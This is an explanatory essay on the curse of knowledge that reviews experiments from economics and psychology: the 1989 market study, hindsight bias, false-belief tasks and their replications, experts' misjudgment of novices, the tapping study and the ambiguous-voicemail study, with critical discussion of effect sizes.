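# The curse of knowledge: why it is hard to think like someone who knows less

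## What the curse of knowledge is and how it was first measured

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to misjudge what people who do not know it will think, predict or understand. They take the less-informed view to be closer to their own than it is. For example, a teacher who knows a proof well expects students to follow it sooner than they do, and a seller who knows about a hidden fault in a car partly assumes that buyers suspect it too. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named the effect in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), using a term that the decision researcher Robin Hogarth had suggested, and proposed a way to measure it.

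Psychologists had documented the error before 1989, but economists had reasons to doubt that it mattered outside the laboratory. Subjects in the earlier studies weren't paid for accuracy and never learned how far off they were. They also didn't trade in a market, where people who avoid the error can profit from those who make it and, in doing so, correct the price. Much economic theory also assumes that people don't make the error. In models of trade between unequally informed parties, the better-informed side works out accurately what the other side believes and exploits it. Camerer and colleagues wanted to see whether the error would persist when subjects were paid for accuracy, given feedback and able to trade.

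### The rule that the bias breaks

Suppose two people forecast the same quantity X, such as a company's earnings per share. One has the information I₀, and the other has I₁, which contains everything in I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is the best forecast given I₀, and E(X | I₁) is the best forecast given I₁.

Now ask the better-informed person a different question: what will the other person forecast? The extra facts have no bearing on the answer, because the other person did not have them. Someone who holds all the material in I₀ can work through it and arrive at the same number. Probability theory calls this the law of iterated expectations:

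E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

In words, the best estimate of the less-informed forecast, for someone who knows more, is simply that forecast. A person under the curse of knowledge lands somewhere between the two forecasts instead, and Camerer and colleagues describe the position with a single number, w:

informed person's estimate of the uninformed forecast = w × E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) × E(X | I₀)

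This w is the bias index. It is 0 when the person obeys the law and 1 when the person acts as if everybody knew what he or she knows. It is calculated as the distance between the person's guess and the uninformed forecast, divided by the distance between the informed and the uninformed forecast. In an invented example, uninformed people forecast earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earns $4.00. An informed person guesses that the uninformed forecast was $3.60. That guess is $0.60 above the uninformed forecast, and the informed forecast is $1.00 above it, so w = 0.6.

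The law assumes that the informed person knows how the other will reason from I₀, but real people are often unsure of that. If I cannot tell what a dense financial report would suggest to a student, the true earnings are a reasonable clue, since a decent report would lead the student roughly towards the truth. A w slightly above zero therefore does not prove that the informed person made a mistake. A better test is whether the extra knowledge makes the guesses worse, because people who use information properly should not become less accurate on average.

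### The 1989 experiment

The first stage collected forecasts from people who did not know the results. Fifty-one students at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, read reports by Value Line, an investment information service, on eight real companies. Each report described the company's prospects and gave its annual earnings per share for the 1970s, but left the 1980 figure blank. The students forecast that figure and earned $1 for each forecast within 10 per cent of the true one. The other participants had to guess these students' mean forecast for each company.

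Two markets followed two months later, each with nine Wharton students who had traded in earlier experiments. These traders saw the same reports with the 1980 box filled in. They knew that the asset they were trading paid a dividend equal to the first group's mean forecast. Its value therefore didn't depend on the company's true earnings, and a trader who paid more because the company had done well overpaid. Each company had two short trading periods. Traders could sell assets they did not own, which let an unbiased trader bet against an inflated price. Before, between and after the two periods, each trader wrote down a guess at the first group's forecast and earned 25 cents if it was within 10 per cent.

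In separate groups, 32 MBA students at the University of Chicago made the same guess without a market. They knew the true earnings and received $1 for each guess within 10 per cent of the right answer. Nineteen had only that incentive, and the other thirteen also learned the right answer after guessing for each company.

The report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals and energy company, suggests how the bias could arise. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to one sentence in the report, an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by an estimated 30 cents and would have a smaller effect in 1980. That sentence looks decisive to a reader who knows the 1980 figure, because it accounts for the whole rise, and such a reader can easily suppose that anyone would have added the 30 cents back. Without the figure, it is one remark among many others, on subjects such as oil reserves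 and the recession.

Market prices ended up between the two benchmarks, and the data ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Feedback made no detectable difference among the Chicago students, but this was a weak test because it compared only 19 people with 13. The direction of the difference also varied from company to company.

The traders' final guesses showed about half as much bias as the Chicago students' guesses. Camerer and colleagues count the difference as significant for three of the eight companies, though one of those three (t = 1.93 with 40 degrees of freedom) is significant only on a one-sided test. For two companies, the traders were slightly more biased than the students.

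They attribute the halving to less biased traders doing more of the trading. They ranked the nine traders in each market from −4 (most biased) to +4 (least biased) by their first guess, and looked at who made each bid, offer and acceptance. If everyone had been equally active, the average rank behind an action would have been 0. It was 0.30, and about 56 per cent of actions came from traders less biased than the median. That is a small imbalance to explain a 50 per cent reduction. The significance test for this imbalance also treats every bid as separate evidence, although the same few people bid repeatedly.

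A larger problem with the 50 per cent figure is that students were not randomly assigned to trade or to guess alone. The traders studied at Wharton and had experience of market experiments, while those who guessed alone studied at Chicago. The traders earned less for an accurate guess but also had trading profits at stake, and they guessed three times per company instead of once. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

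As a check, another 31 Chicago students guessed the Wharton forecasts without knowing the true earnings, and their guesses showed no systematic error. The bias therefore came from knowing the earnings, not from any general trouble Chicago students had predicting Wharton students.

Some evidence from inside the markets also suggests that trading itself reduced the bias. Of the 131 changes of guess that clearly raised or lowered a trader's bias, 63 per cent lowered it. But no group guessed repeatedly without trading, so reconsidering the question might have had the same effect. I trust the finding that the bias persists despite payment and a market much more than the estimate of how much a market reduces it.

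### When the bias helps other people

A bias that costs a person money can still benefit other people. Economists have long worried about markets like the one for used cars, where sellers know the quality and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars keep them, and sales that would have benefited both sides never happen.

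If sellers suffer from the curse of knowledge, the owner of a lemon partly believes that buyers can see the fault, and so asks for less. The price then reflects some of the information that buyers lacked, and the market moves closer to how it would work if everyone were fully informed. Camerer and colleagues expect the same effect when investment banks price shares for the public and when experts taste wine before it goes on sale. They also cite bargaining experiments in which only one side knew how much money there was to divide. The informed side offered more when the sum was larger, which revealed information about its size, although a shrewd bargainer would have made the same offer whatever the sum.

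The 1989 experiment did not test this paradox, because all its traders had the same information and none sold to an uninformed buyer. The argument also works better for bad goods than for good ones. A merchant who prices a fine wine at what an expert would pay may fail to sell it, and then nobody gains.

### Paying for knowledge that makes judgment worse

The traders of 1989 had no say in what they knew. Outside the laboratory people choose which facts to acquire and which advisers to hire, and someone who understood the curse of knowledge would sometimes turn information down. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, gave people that choice. (This Weber is Roberto Weber, not the Martin Weber of the 1989 paper.)

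Their first experiment used puzzles that require sudden insight. Fourteen students had ten minutes to solve one. Another 99 predicted how long a given solver would take, and about half of them knew the solution. Predictors earned one cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if the prediction exceeded the solver's actual time. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting those who never finished as 600. Predictors who knew the solution guessed 216 seconds, and those who did not guessed 281. Both groups guessed far too low, perhaps partly because overestimates earned nothing, so knowing the solution accounts for only part of the error. Informed predictors also earned less, averaging $1.46 against $1.77 for the others, a difference on the edge of significance (p = 0.07).

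Another 53 students then chose which kind of predictor would determine their own pay. Of these, 33 (62 per cent) chose an informed one, which is hard to distinguish from an even split in such a small group. The students' stated expectations about who would earn more are better evidence, since they favoured the informed predictors by a significant margin.

In the second experiment, 66 students watched clips that switched between two nearly identical photographs, and predicted what share of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference. The true share was 20 per cent. Students who did not have the answer predicted 30 per cent on average and earned an average of $1.21, while those who had it predicted 58 per cent and earned $0.45. Students who spotted the difference unaided predicted 63 per cent, even though they had experienced how hard it was to find.

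These losses suggest that a positive w is a mistake. If people were treating the truth as a sensible clue to what others think, they should have predicted at least as well with it as without it, but they predicted worse.

For one of the three clips, each student could pay 50 cents to learn the difference before predicting. Nineteen of the 66 (29 per cent) did so, and none of them earned anything from the prediction. About 5 per cent paid when this choice came with the first clip, and 40 per cent when it came later. Charging a price may also lead people to think the information is worth having. An earlier pilot by Camerer avoided that problem by auctioning the true earnings figures from the 1989 study to 18 people, who could bid negative prices. Most offered money at first, but after the fourth round very few did, and some wanted to be paid to take the information.

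Experience helped in the third experiment too, though slowly. In each of six rounds, 59 students chose between informed and uninformed predictors from the photograph task, and choosing an informed one cost ten cents. From the third round on, they also learned how many people had actually seen the difference. The share who paid for an informed predictor fell from 37 per cent in the second round to 19 per cent in the last.

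Loewenstein and colleagues warn against generalizing these results to all knowledge. The solution to an insight puzzle looks obvious once people have seen it, which makes it hard for them to see how difficult the puzzle is. Learning the answer to a trivia question can instead make the difficulty clearer, because someone surprised by the answer can infer that few people will get it right.

### Hindsight bias: the earlier self as the less-informed mind

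The less-informed person can be one's own past self. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. In the formula, I₀ is then what a person knew last year, and I₁ adds what has happened since. In *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016) treat hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge as one difficulty in setting aside what one now knows, and connect it with the false-belief tasks that psychologists give to young children.

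The founding study was published fourteen years before the curse of knowledge was named. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. One event was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814; the others were a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. Some students read only the description. The rest also read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of the outcomes presented as real were false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

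In all 24 comparisons, reading an ending raised students' estimates of how likely that ending was, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read no ending to the Gurka war put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent.

This first experiment does not establish an error, because a person who learns how a war ended may reasonably revise their judgment of it. In his next two experiments, Fischhoff directly asked participants for the view of someone who did not know the ending. In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and answered as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high.

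The third experiment measured the curse of knowledge in the 1989 sense, though no money was involved. Ninety-four students estimated the answers of students at other universities who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending rated that outcome 8.7 points higher, on average, than classmates who made the same estimate without one, and the shift was in the expected direction for 14 of the 16 outcomes. For example, students who read that the Gurkas had won thought that uninformed students would give a Gurka victory a 42.6 per cent chance, compared with 24.5 per cent among those who read no ending. Estimating for someone else reduced the effect by only about two points from the original 10.8, a reduction that Fischhoff could not distinguish from chance.

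These shifts are modest on the scale of w. Someone who knows the outcome in effect gives it a probability of 100 per cent, while uninformed people give each of the four exclusive outcomes 25 per cent on average. The largest possible shift is therefore 75 points, so a shift of 8.7 points makes w roughly 0.12. The students somewhat overestimated how likely others had thought the actual outcome was.

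Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The Gurka passage included a line about British officers learning caution only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated its relevance 4.3 with no ending and 5.8 after reading that the British had won. In the later experiments, students who knew the ending assumed that they would have judged relevance the same way without it, and that uninformed strangers would too. The 30 cents in the Diamond Shamrock report could mislead in the same way.

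Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, followed his second experiment very closely with 890 people and found the bias again, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. The open-science group FORRT's replication atlas lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its description resembles the Brazilian study so closely that the two may share data.

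The larger study deserves more weight, and the smaller one's pooled estimate at least points the same way. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports findings of the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings. The Brazilian result is still a reason not to treat 0.60 as a constant. Both teams also chose the experiment in which people had to set aside the outcome and answer for themselves, so their results are only indirect evidence about judgments of other people.

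In those experiments, people gave a hypothetical answer. In what Ghrear and colleagues call the memory design, people answer first, learn the truth later and then recall what they said. Fischhoff describes a study of this kind that he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events that had not.

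When people recall their own earlier judgment, they can draw on a stored memory of it, which they don't have when they estimate someone else's. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, a study of political hindsight bias, describes two ways recall can go wrong. Learning the outcome may damage the memory or make it harder to retrieve. Alternatively, people may reconstruct their old answer by starting from the outcome and adjusting too little. Reconstruction is the only option when the answer was someone else's, so a good memory can protect people from hindsight bias but doesn't help them predict a stranger's answer.

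People can also misremember what they expected without feeling that they knew it all along. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved towards the outcome, but their ratings of its foreseeability and inevitability went down.

Some of the distortion may be a by-product of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, had people estimate the sugar content of foods, learn the true values and then recall their first estimates. Hindsight bias was closely associated with better estimates for new foods. In the earlier study they were replicating, recall shifted even when people had learned only the values of other items in the same domain. On this account, people rebuild an old answer from general knowledge that has since improved, and they have to use the same knowledge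 to guess what a stranger would say.

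## Why people misjudge what others know, and by how much

When people guess whether a stranger knows something, they can nearly always use whether they know it themselves as evidence. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued that this is a reasonable first guess, because people with similar backgrounds know many of the same things, so a question that one of them finds easy tends to be easier for the others too. People then need to correct the guess for whatever is unusual about their own knowledge, and on Nickerson's account they do, but not by enough. On the bias index, they start at w = 1 and stop before they reach 0.

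That leaves open why the correction falls short. Psychologists have offered three explanations, which make different predictions.

One explanation is that people cannot fully suppress what they know, so it affects their estimates of what others know. If this is right, people would rely too much on their own knowledge, and increasingly so as they learn something better. Getting them to rely on it less would improve their estimates.

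Another explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. People recall a well-learned answer quickly and mistake that ease for a sign that everybody would find the question easy. If this is right, people should show the bias when a question feels easy, even if they don't know the answer, and should not show it when they have learned something that still feels strange to them.

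The remaining explanation is that people lose useful cues. Before they learn the answer to a question, they can judge its difficulty from their own struggle with it, because a question that took them twenty seconds probably gives others trouble too. Once they have learned the answers, every question feels quick, and they can no longer use their own experience to tell the hard ones from the easy ones. They might then sensibly discount that experience and still judge badly, because they have nothing better to use.

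The fluency explanation has some direct support. In *A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?*, Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 359 undergraduates and concluded that misread fluency is enough to produce the bias, though that doesn't make it the usual cause. Work with children also supports this explanation, according to Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* In two experiments, children learned the answers to factual questions and guessed how many of their peers would know them. They guessed too high after learning familiar answers but not after learning unfamiliar ones. This difference is harder to explain as a simple failure to suppress knowledge, since children would have to suppress unfamiliar answers too, although they may hold those answers so weakly that suppressing them takes little effort.

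### What happens as people learn the answers

The most detailed comparison of the three explanations is Tullis and Feder's (2022) *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*. They measured two kinds of accuracy. Calibration, the subject of nearly all the earlier research, is whether estimates of what others know are right on average. Resolution is whether estimates correctly separate what others find easy from what they find hard. A teacher who overestimates every mark by ten points has poor calibration but perfect resolution.

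In the first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. On each pass, they answered every question, saw the right answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. The true figures, collected earlier from a separate group of 100 students, ranged from 2 to 89 per cent and averaged 44.

The students' own scores rose from 43 per cent in the first round to 88 per cent in the third. Their estimates for other people rose from 53 to 57 per cent, and their overestimate grew from 9 points to 12 (d = 0.28, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Resolution, the correlation between estimated and true difficulty, fell from 0.55 to 0.49 (d = 0.34). Most of the overestimate was present in the first round, after the students had seen the answer only once.

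Tullis and Feder also calculated how closely each student's estimates followed that student's own experience, meaning whether they had answered correctly and how long they took. They compared this reliance with the validity of the experience, meaning how closely it tracked the real difficulty of the questions. In their linear fits, reliance fell from about 0.57 in the first round to 0.30 in the third, while validity fell from about 0.48 to 0.29. Students therefore relied heavily on their own experience at first, and less as it became less useful. The gap between reliance and validity nearly closed, whereas suppression predicts that it would widen.

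The second experiment withheld the answers to a random half of the questions. For those questions, the students' average estimates were within a point of correct in every round. For the questions with answers, the fitted overestimate grew from about 6 points to about 10. This is good evidence that learning the answers causes the overestimate. Someone who assumed that everybody knew every answer would overestimate by 56 points, so w rose from roughly 0.1 to 0.17, close to the 0.12 implied by Fischhoff's hindsight experiment with strangers.

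The result for resolution supports the lost-cues explanation less than Tullis and Feder's summary suggests. Resolution got worse by the same amount (d = 0.19) whether or not students had seen the answers. Students who never saw an answer learned nothing, and their own experience remained as valid a cue as before, so learning can't explain their decline. Merely repeating the task seems to have made the estimates noisier.

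In the third experiment, students did not have to answer before estimating. Neither kind of accuracy changed significantly over the rounds, even though the students learned many of the answers they saw. They still gave higher estimates for questions shown with an answer.

The fourth experiment made that comparison directly, with 352 students. They first studied the answers to some questions once, twice or three times and never saw the answers to others. Half then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, and half made all their estimates first. Estimating first reduced students' reliance on their own experience from 0.55 to 0.48, but resolution barely changed (0.47 against 0.48). In both groups, overestimates grew with the number of times students had studied an answer, though slightly less among those who estimated first.

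Tullis and Feder conclude that the students' problem was a lack of good cues about other people, not too much reliance on themselves. The fourth experiment is a fairly mild test of that, because reliance was still 0.48, well above the validity of 0.35, and a bigger reduction might have helped. The gap between the two numbers is also hard to interpret, because someone with no other information should follow their own experience closely even when it is a poor guide.

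These experiments are evidence against the idea that people rely more on their own knowledge as they acquire it. They don't establish why the average estimate is too high, which is the error the bias index measures. Tullis and Feder acknowledge this and say that either fluency or too small a correction could cause the error.

### The violin task and its replications

The best-known test of the bias in adults adapts the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that another person moved without their knowledge. Adults pass the ordinary version easily, so Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) asked them for probabilities, which can reveal a small bias.

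In one experiment, participants read a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants give the percentage chance that Vicki will look first in each container. Blue is the obvious answer, but red is plausible too, because Vicki might go to the spot where she left the violin.

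About 50 students read each of three versions, which differed in a few words:

- Some read only that Denise had moved the violin to "another container". They gave red 23 per cent and blue 71 per cent.
- Some read that the violin was now in the red container. They gave red 34 per cent and blue 59 per cent.
- Some read that it was in the purple container, which stood in a different place. They gave red 19 per cent, and their ratings of purple and blue did not differ significantly from those of the students who didn't know where the violin was.

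The 11-point difference for the red container (a d of about 0.47) is the curse of knowledge in this task. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' judgment only when they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act on it. The purple result only weakly supports the idea that knowledge doesn't distort judgment without such a reason, because hardly anyone gave purple more than a few per cent in any version, which left little room for a difference to show.

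Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, planned to use the task to measure individual ability and ended up running it seven times, with 3,074 people. Three of the experiments used the original materials unchanged, and a fourth changed only the order of the containers. Six of the seven differences were in the same direction as the original, but only two were clearly significant. The combined effect was d = 0.20, less than half the original. The difference between people who knew the violin was in the red container and people who knew it was in the purple one, which measures the effect of plausibility, shrank from 0.65 to 0.24.

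In a student project at Stanford, *Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’*, Abutto (2023) tested 374 people online. Participants estimated how likely a character who had not seen her violin being moved was to look for it first in the red container. Those who knew it was there put the chance at 24.0 per cent, against 20.5 per cent among those who did not know (p = 0.14).

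| Study | Rating of red by people who knew | Rating by people who did not | Difference | Approximate w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Bloom | 34% | 23% | 11 points | 0.14 |
| Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, all seven experiments | 25.7% | 21.0% | 4.7 points | 0.06 |
| Abutto | 24.0% | 20.5% | 3.5 points | 0.04 |

In the last column, w = 1 means complete certainty that Vicki will go to the red container. The combined percentages for the seven experiments are averages weighted by the number of participants.

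Abutto also pooled four samples (the new one, the original and two earlier student replications, neither of them significant) and found a difference of 4.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 8.5. That figure needs some caution because it includes the original study, whose large effect is in doubt, and because one of the other estimates is a reconstruction that Abutto made with ChatGPT from incomplete statistics. Without the original, the same calculation gives 3.9 points, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 7.7. The pool leaves out Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's experiments, so their similar result of 4.7 points gives the 4.9 figure some independent support.

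FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, lists one replication of the study, with the outcome "failed". The effect can still be "small but real", because the outcome depends on whether the new data support the effect that the original study reported, not on whether the difference is zero. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt used a standard based on what the original study could have detected. With about 50 people in each condition, that study had roughly a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, so its significant result was not good evidence for an effect that small. The replication failed by this standard, but the difference across all seven experiments was clearly not zero (p < 0.001).

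A single non-significant result is weak evidence either way. A study needs 394 people in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Abutto had about 124, and a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.20 about two times in three.

If knowing the violin's location made it harder to take Vicki's view, people who knew it should have been less confident that she would look in the blue container. But across the seven experiments, they did not rate blue significantly lower than people who did not know. In Abutto's data they rated it slightly higher, at 66 per cent against 60, and the extra weight on red came from the green and purple containers. In one of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated red higher than people who did not know where it was. The small difference may therefore arise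 because naming a container changes how people divide their remaining doubt among the other containers, without changing their view of what Vicki believes.

So the violin task gives only weak evidence that adults struggle with other people's false beliefs, but it does not show that the curse of knowledge is small everywhere. In Loewenstein, Moore and Weber's photograph experiment, students predicted how many classmates would spot a difference that they could see themselves. The same kind of calculation gives a w of roughly 0.4 for these students. Nothing in their task reminded them how hard the search had been, whereas readers of the violin story are told that Vicki was outside.

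### What children's mistakes measure

In the standard false-belief task, a child watches an object being moved from one container to another while someone else is away. Most three-year-olds say that the absent person will look where the object is now, and most children answer correctly by about five. Many psychologists have taken this as the age at which children understand that people can have false beliefs. But a child who fails might already understand this and be unable to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is.

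Ghrear and colleagues tried to separate the two with 230 children aged three to six. Each child heard four stories, each involving four containers. In two stories the child learned exactly where the object had gone, and in the other two only that it had gone to one of the other containers. Three-year-olds had an estimated 26 per cent chance of answering correctly when they knew the new location and 58 per cent when they did not. For older children the chance was between 50 and 60 per cent in both kinds of story. When children who knew the location answered incorrectly, they picked the object's real location 80 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing at random.

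Ghrear and colleagues infer that the standard task largely measures how well children overcome the curse of knowledge, and that much of the improvement between ages three and five reflects this rather than a new understanding of minds. The results show that the standard task mixes the two abilities, but they are less conclusive about what three-year-olds understand. A child who doesn't know where the ball went could name the container where Sally left it without thinking about her beliefs, because it is the only container the story connects with the ball.

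Other experiments that hid the location also gave mixed results. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) found that children of two and a half could pass when a character took the object away, provided they had practised answering similar questions. Call and Tomasello (1999) found a version with an unknown location as hard as the standard one, even for four-year-olds, though their procedure was very different. Setoh and colleagues explain their result by suppression, since a child who doesn't know the location has no urge to point at it that must be suppressed. Ghrear and colleagues prefer an explanation based on fluency, the ease with which the child recalls the location. Hiding the location removes both the knowledge and the ease of recalling it, so these experiments can't show which explanation is right.

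### Whether experts are worse judges of beginners

Experts have spent years with their subject and have often watched many beginners, so they have information about novices that someone who has only learned forty trivia answers lacks. They ought to predict novices at least as well as anyone else does.

In two studies reported in *The curse of expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds found that people with more expertise were less accurate at predicting how long novices would take over a task, and tended to underestimate the time. The first study compared predictions by experts, intermediate users and novices for a complex task. The second manipulated expertise experimentally, which rules out the possibility that people who become experts were poor judges to begin with. Hinds's suggestion that intermediate users may be the best judges is more tentative.

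Studies of mathematics teachers find a related mistake in judging which problems students find hard, which the education researcher Mitchell Nathan and his colleagues call the expert blind spot. Suppose a plumber charges $40 for a visit plus $25 an hour and sends a bill for $115. A student could be asked to find the number of hours from this story or from the equation 25x + 40 = 115. In *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked teachers and education researchers to rank problems by difficulty and compared the rankings with students' performance. Of the 67 teachers, 76 per cent predicted that algebra students would find equations easiest, but the students found them hardest (Nathan, 2004). Most of the 35 researchers also expected the stories to be harder than the equations (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004).

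The teachers' reasons fit the fluency explanation well. They described equations as "familiar" and "straightforward", as they are to someone who has used them for years. But their rankings also closely matched the order implicit in textbooks. Teachers who have always taught equations before word problems may have picked up from the curriculum the belief that equations are easier, and would then believe it regardless of how easy they found algebra themselves.

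There is some evidence that teachers' own knowledge of mathematics affects how they think students learn it. For *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* (2000), Nathan and Koedinger ran a further survey of 105 teachers from primary to high school. More agreed than disagreed that students should master equations before word problems, and the high school teachers agreed most strongly. Nathan and Anthony Petrosino then studied 48 trainee teachers for *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003). Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to see equations as a necessary first step, whatever programme they were in and whether or not they planned to teach.

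In a doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, Lo (2006) repeated the ranking task with 40 trainee teachers and found the same association. One trainee Lo interviewed was strong in algebra but did not put equations first, so mathematical knowledge does not always lead to the mistake. According to Lo, the better judges in the 2003 study had taken fewer advanced mathematics courses and more courses on how to teach, so some of their advantage could come from what they had learned about students.

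These studies compare people who know more mathematics with people who know less, so they cannot show whether people of intermediate skill are the best judges. Tullis and Feder's second experiment, which used a much simpler task, offers a hint. It measured resolution, or how well students told hard questions from easy ones. The fitted values were about 0.44 when students had never seen the answers, 0.55 after they had seen them once and 0.50 after three times. Knowing an answer helped, as Loewenstein and colleagues had suggested it might with trivia, but repetition reversed part of the gain. However, students' average estimates were most accurate when they had not seen the answers. The best amount of knowledge may therefore depend on what the judgment is for. A teacher deciding which topics need the most time has to rank their difficulty correctly, while one deciding how much a class can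 cover in a term needs an accurate average.

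## Why explanations fail and what helps

Someone explaining a subject has to judge what the audience already knows and how they will interpret the explanation. The second judgment can be harder, because people who know what a sentence means tend to hear that meaning in it, even when the words could also mean something else.

### The tapping study

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990), a Stanford doctoral dissertation. One person chose a well-known song and tapped its rhythm on a table while another tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of the 120 songs, or 2.5 per cent.

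Chip and Dan Heath made the study famous in *Made to Stick* (2007), a book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. They say the tappers heard the song in their heads and couldn't imagine hearing only the taps. Lawyers and preachers now use the story too. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* compares the tappers to lawyers whose opening statements make sense only to people who have read the case file, and The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* offers the Heaths' version as a sermon illustration.

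The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newton never published it outside the dissertation, and a search found no direct replication. The gap between 50 and 2.5 per cent shows that the tappers were overconfident, but it doesn't prove that knowing the song caused this. People often underestimate hard tasks even when they have no special knowledge. In Loewenstein, Moore and Weber's puzzle experiment, even predictors who did not know the solution expected solvers to finish much sooner than they did.

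To test whether knowing the song caused the tappers' error, a study needs a comparison group who hear the taps without knowing the song and predict how many listeners will name it. Knowing the song would explain nearly all of the error if this group predicted 5 per cent, but very little if they predicted 45 per cent. The popular accounts mention no such group. If the whole error came from knowing the song, the bias index w would be about 0.49, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

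The 2.5 per cent may also understate how much the listeners recognized, since people can know a tune without being able to name it. According to the Heaths, the tappers chose from a list of 25 songs. Listeners guessing blindly from that list would have been right 4 per cent of the time, so they probably had to come up with the titles themselves.

### Feelings that seem to show

Psychologists also cite Newton's study, which Dale Griffin and Lee Ross described in 1991, as evidence of a related bias called the illusion of transparency. This is the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's thoughts, feelings or intended meaning. Progress Focused's *The illusion of transparency* (2020) calls the study one of the first demonstrations of this bias.

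Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec tested this illusion in *The illusion of transparency* (1998). In one experiment, people sipped pleasant and unpleasant drinks while trying to keep a neutral face. They then estimated how many observers could tell from a video which drinks had tasted bad. The tasters thought their disgust was more visible than it was. In other experiments, liars overestimated how easily people could detect their lies.

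Gilovich and colleagues explain the illusion of transparency much as Nickerson explained misjudgments of what others know: people start from their own experience and correct too little for the difference. But disgust is a sensation as well as information. An onlooker who learns that a drink was foul knows the same fact as the taster but hasn't felt sick, so they might be less inclined to think the taster's disgust showed. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators also overestimated how well the other side could tell what their preferences were, and one of their studies ruled out the curse of knowledge as the whole explanation. A remedy for the curse of knowledge may therefore not work for the illusion of transparency, or the reverse.

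### The ambiguous voicemail

Written and spoken explanations fall somewhere between the trivia questions and the foul drinks. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and this knowledge changes how the message sounds to the speaker.

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, measured the effect with 70 students and twelve short stories. In one story, Tom sees a comedian recommended by a friend. Half the students read that Tom loved the show and half that he hated it. All then heard the same voicemail, in which Tom told another friend, Steve, in a fairly flat voice that Steve had to see for himself how hilarious the comedian was. Thirty students judged whether Tom was being sarcastic. The other forty predicted whether Steve, who didn't know if Tom had liked the show, would think so. A "yes" scored 1, a "maybe" 0 and a "no"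 −1.

| | Tom disliked the event | Tom liked the event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tom meant | 0.61 | −0.52 | 1.13 |
| How the friend would take it | 0.34 | −0.27 | 0.61 |

The friend hears the same recording whatever Tom thought of the event, so the difference in the second row should be zero, however real friends would understand the message. Not having to find out how they would understand it is a strength of this design. Dividing 0.61 by 1.13 gives a w of about 0.54.

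The students allowed for the friend's ignorance, but only about half as much as they needed to. This w is several times the 0.1 to 0.17 in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiment, though the three-point scale makes the comparison rough. One likely reason for the difference is that a voicemail sounds different to someone who knows the speaker had a miserable evening, while a trivia question looks the same whether or not you know the answer.

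Listeners can also misunderstand a message without realizing it, whereas people who can't answer a trivia question usually know that they can't. If Steve takes Tom's sarcastic message as sincere, he has no reason to ask what Tom meant, and Tom may not find out until Steve has bought a ticket.

Epley and colleagues also proposed a reason why people correct too little. They suggested that people start from their own view, adjust it in small steps, and stop at the first plausible guess at what the other person thinks, which is usually still too close to their own view. Consistent with this, time pressure increased the bias in one of their experiments.

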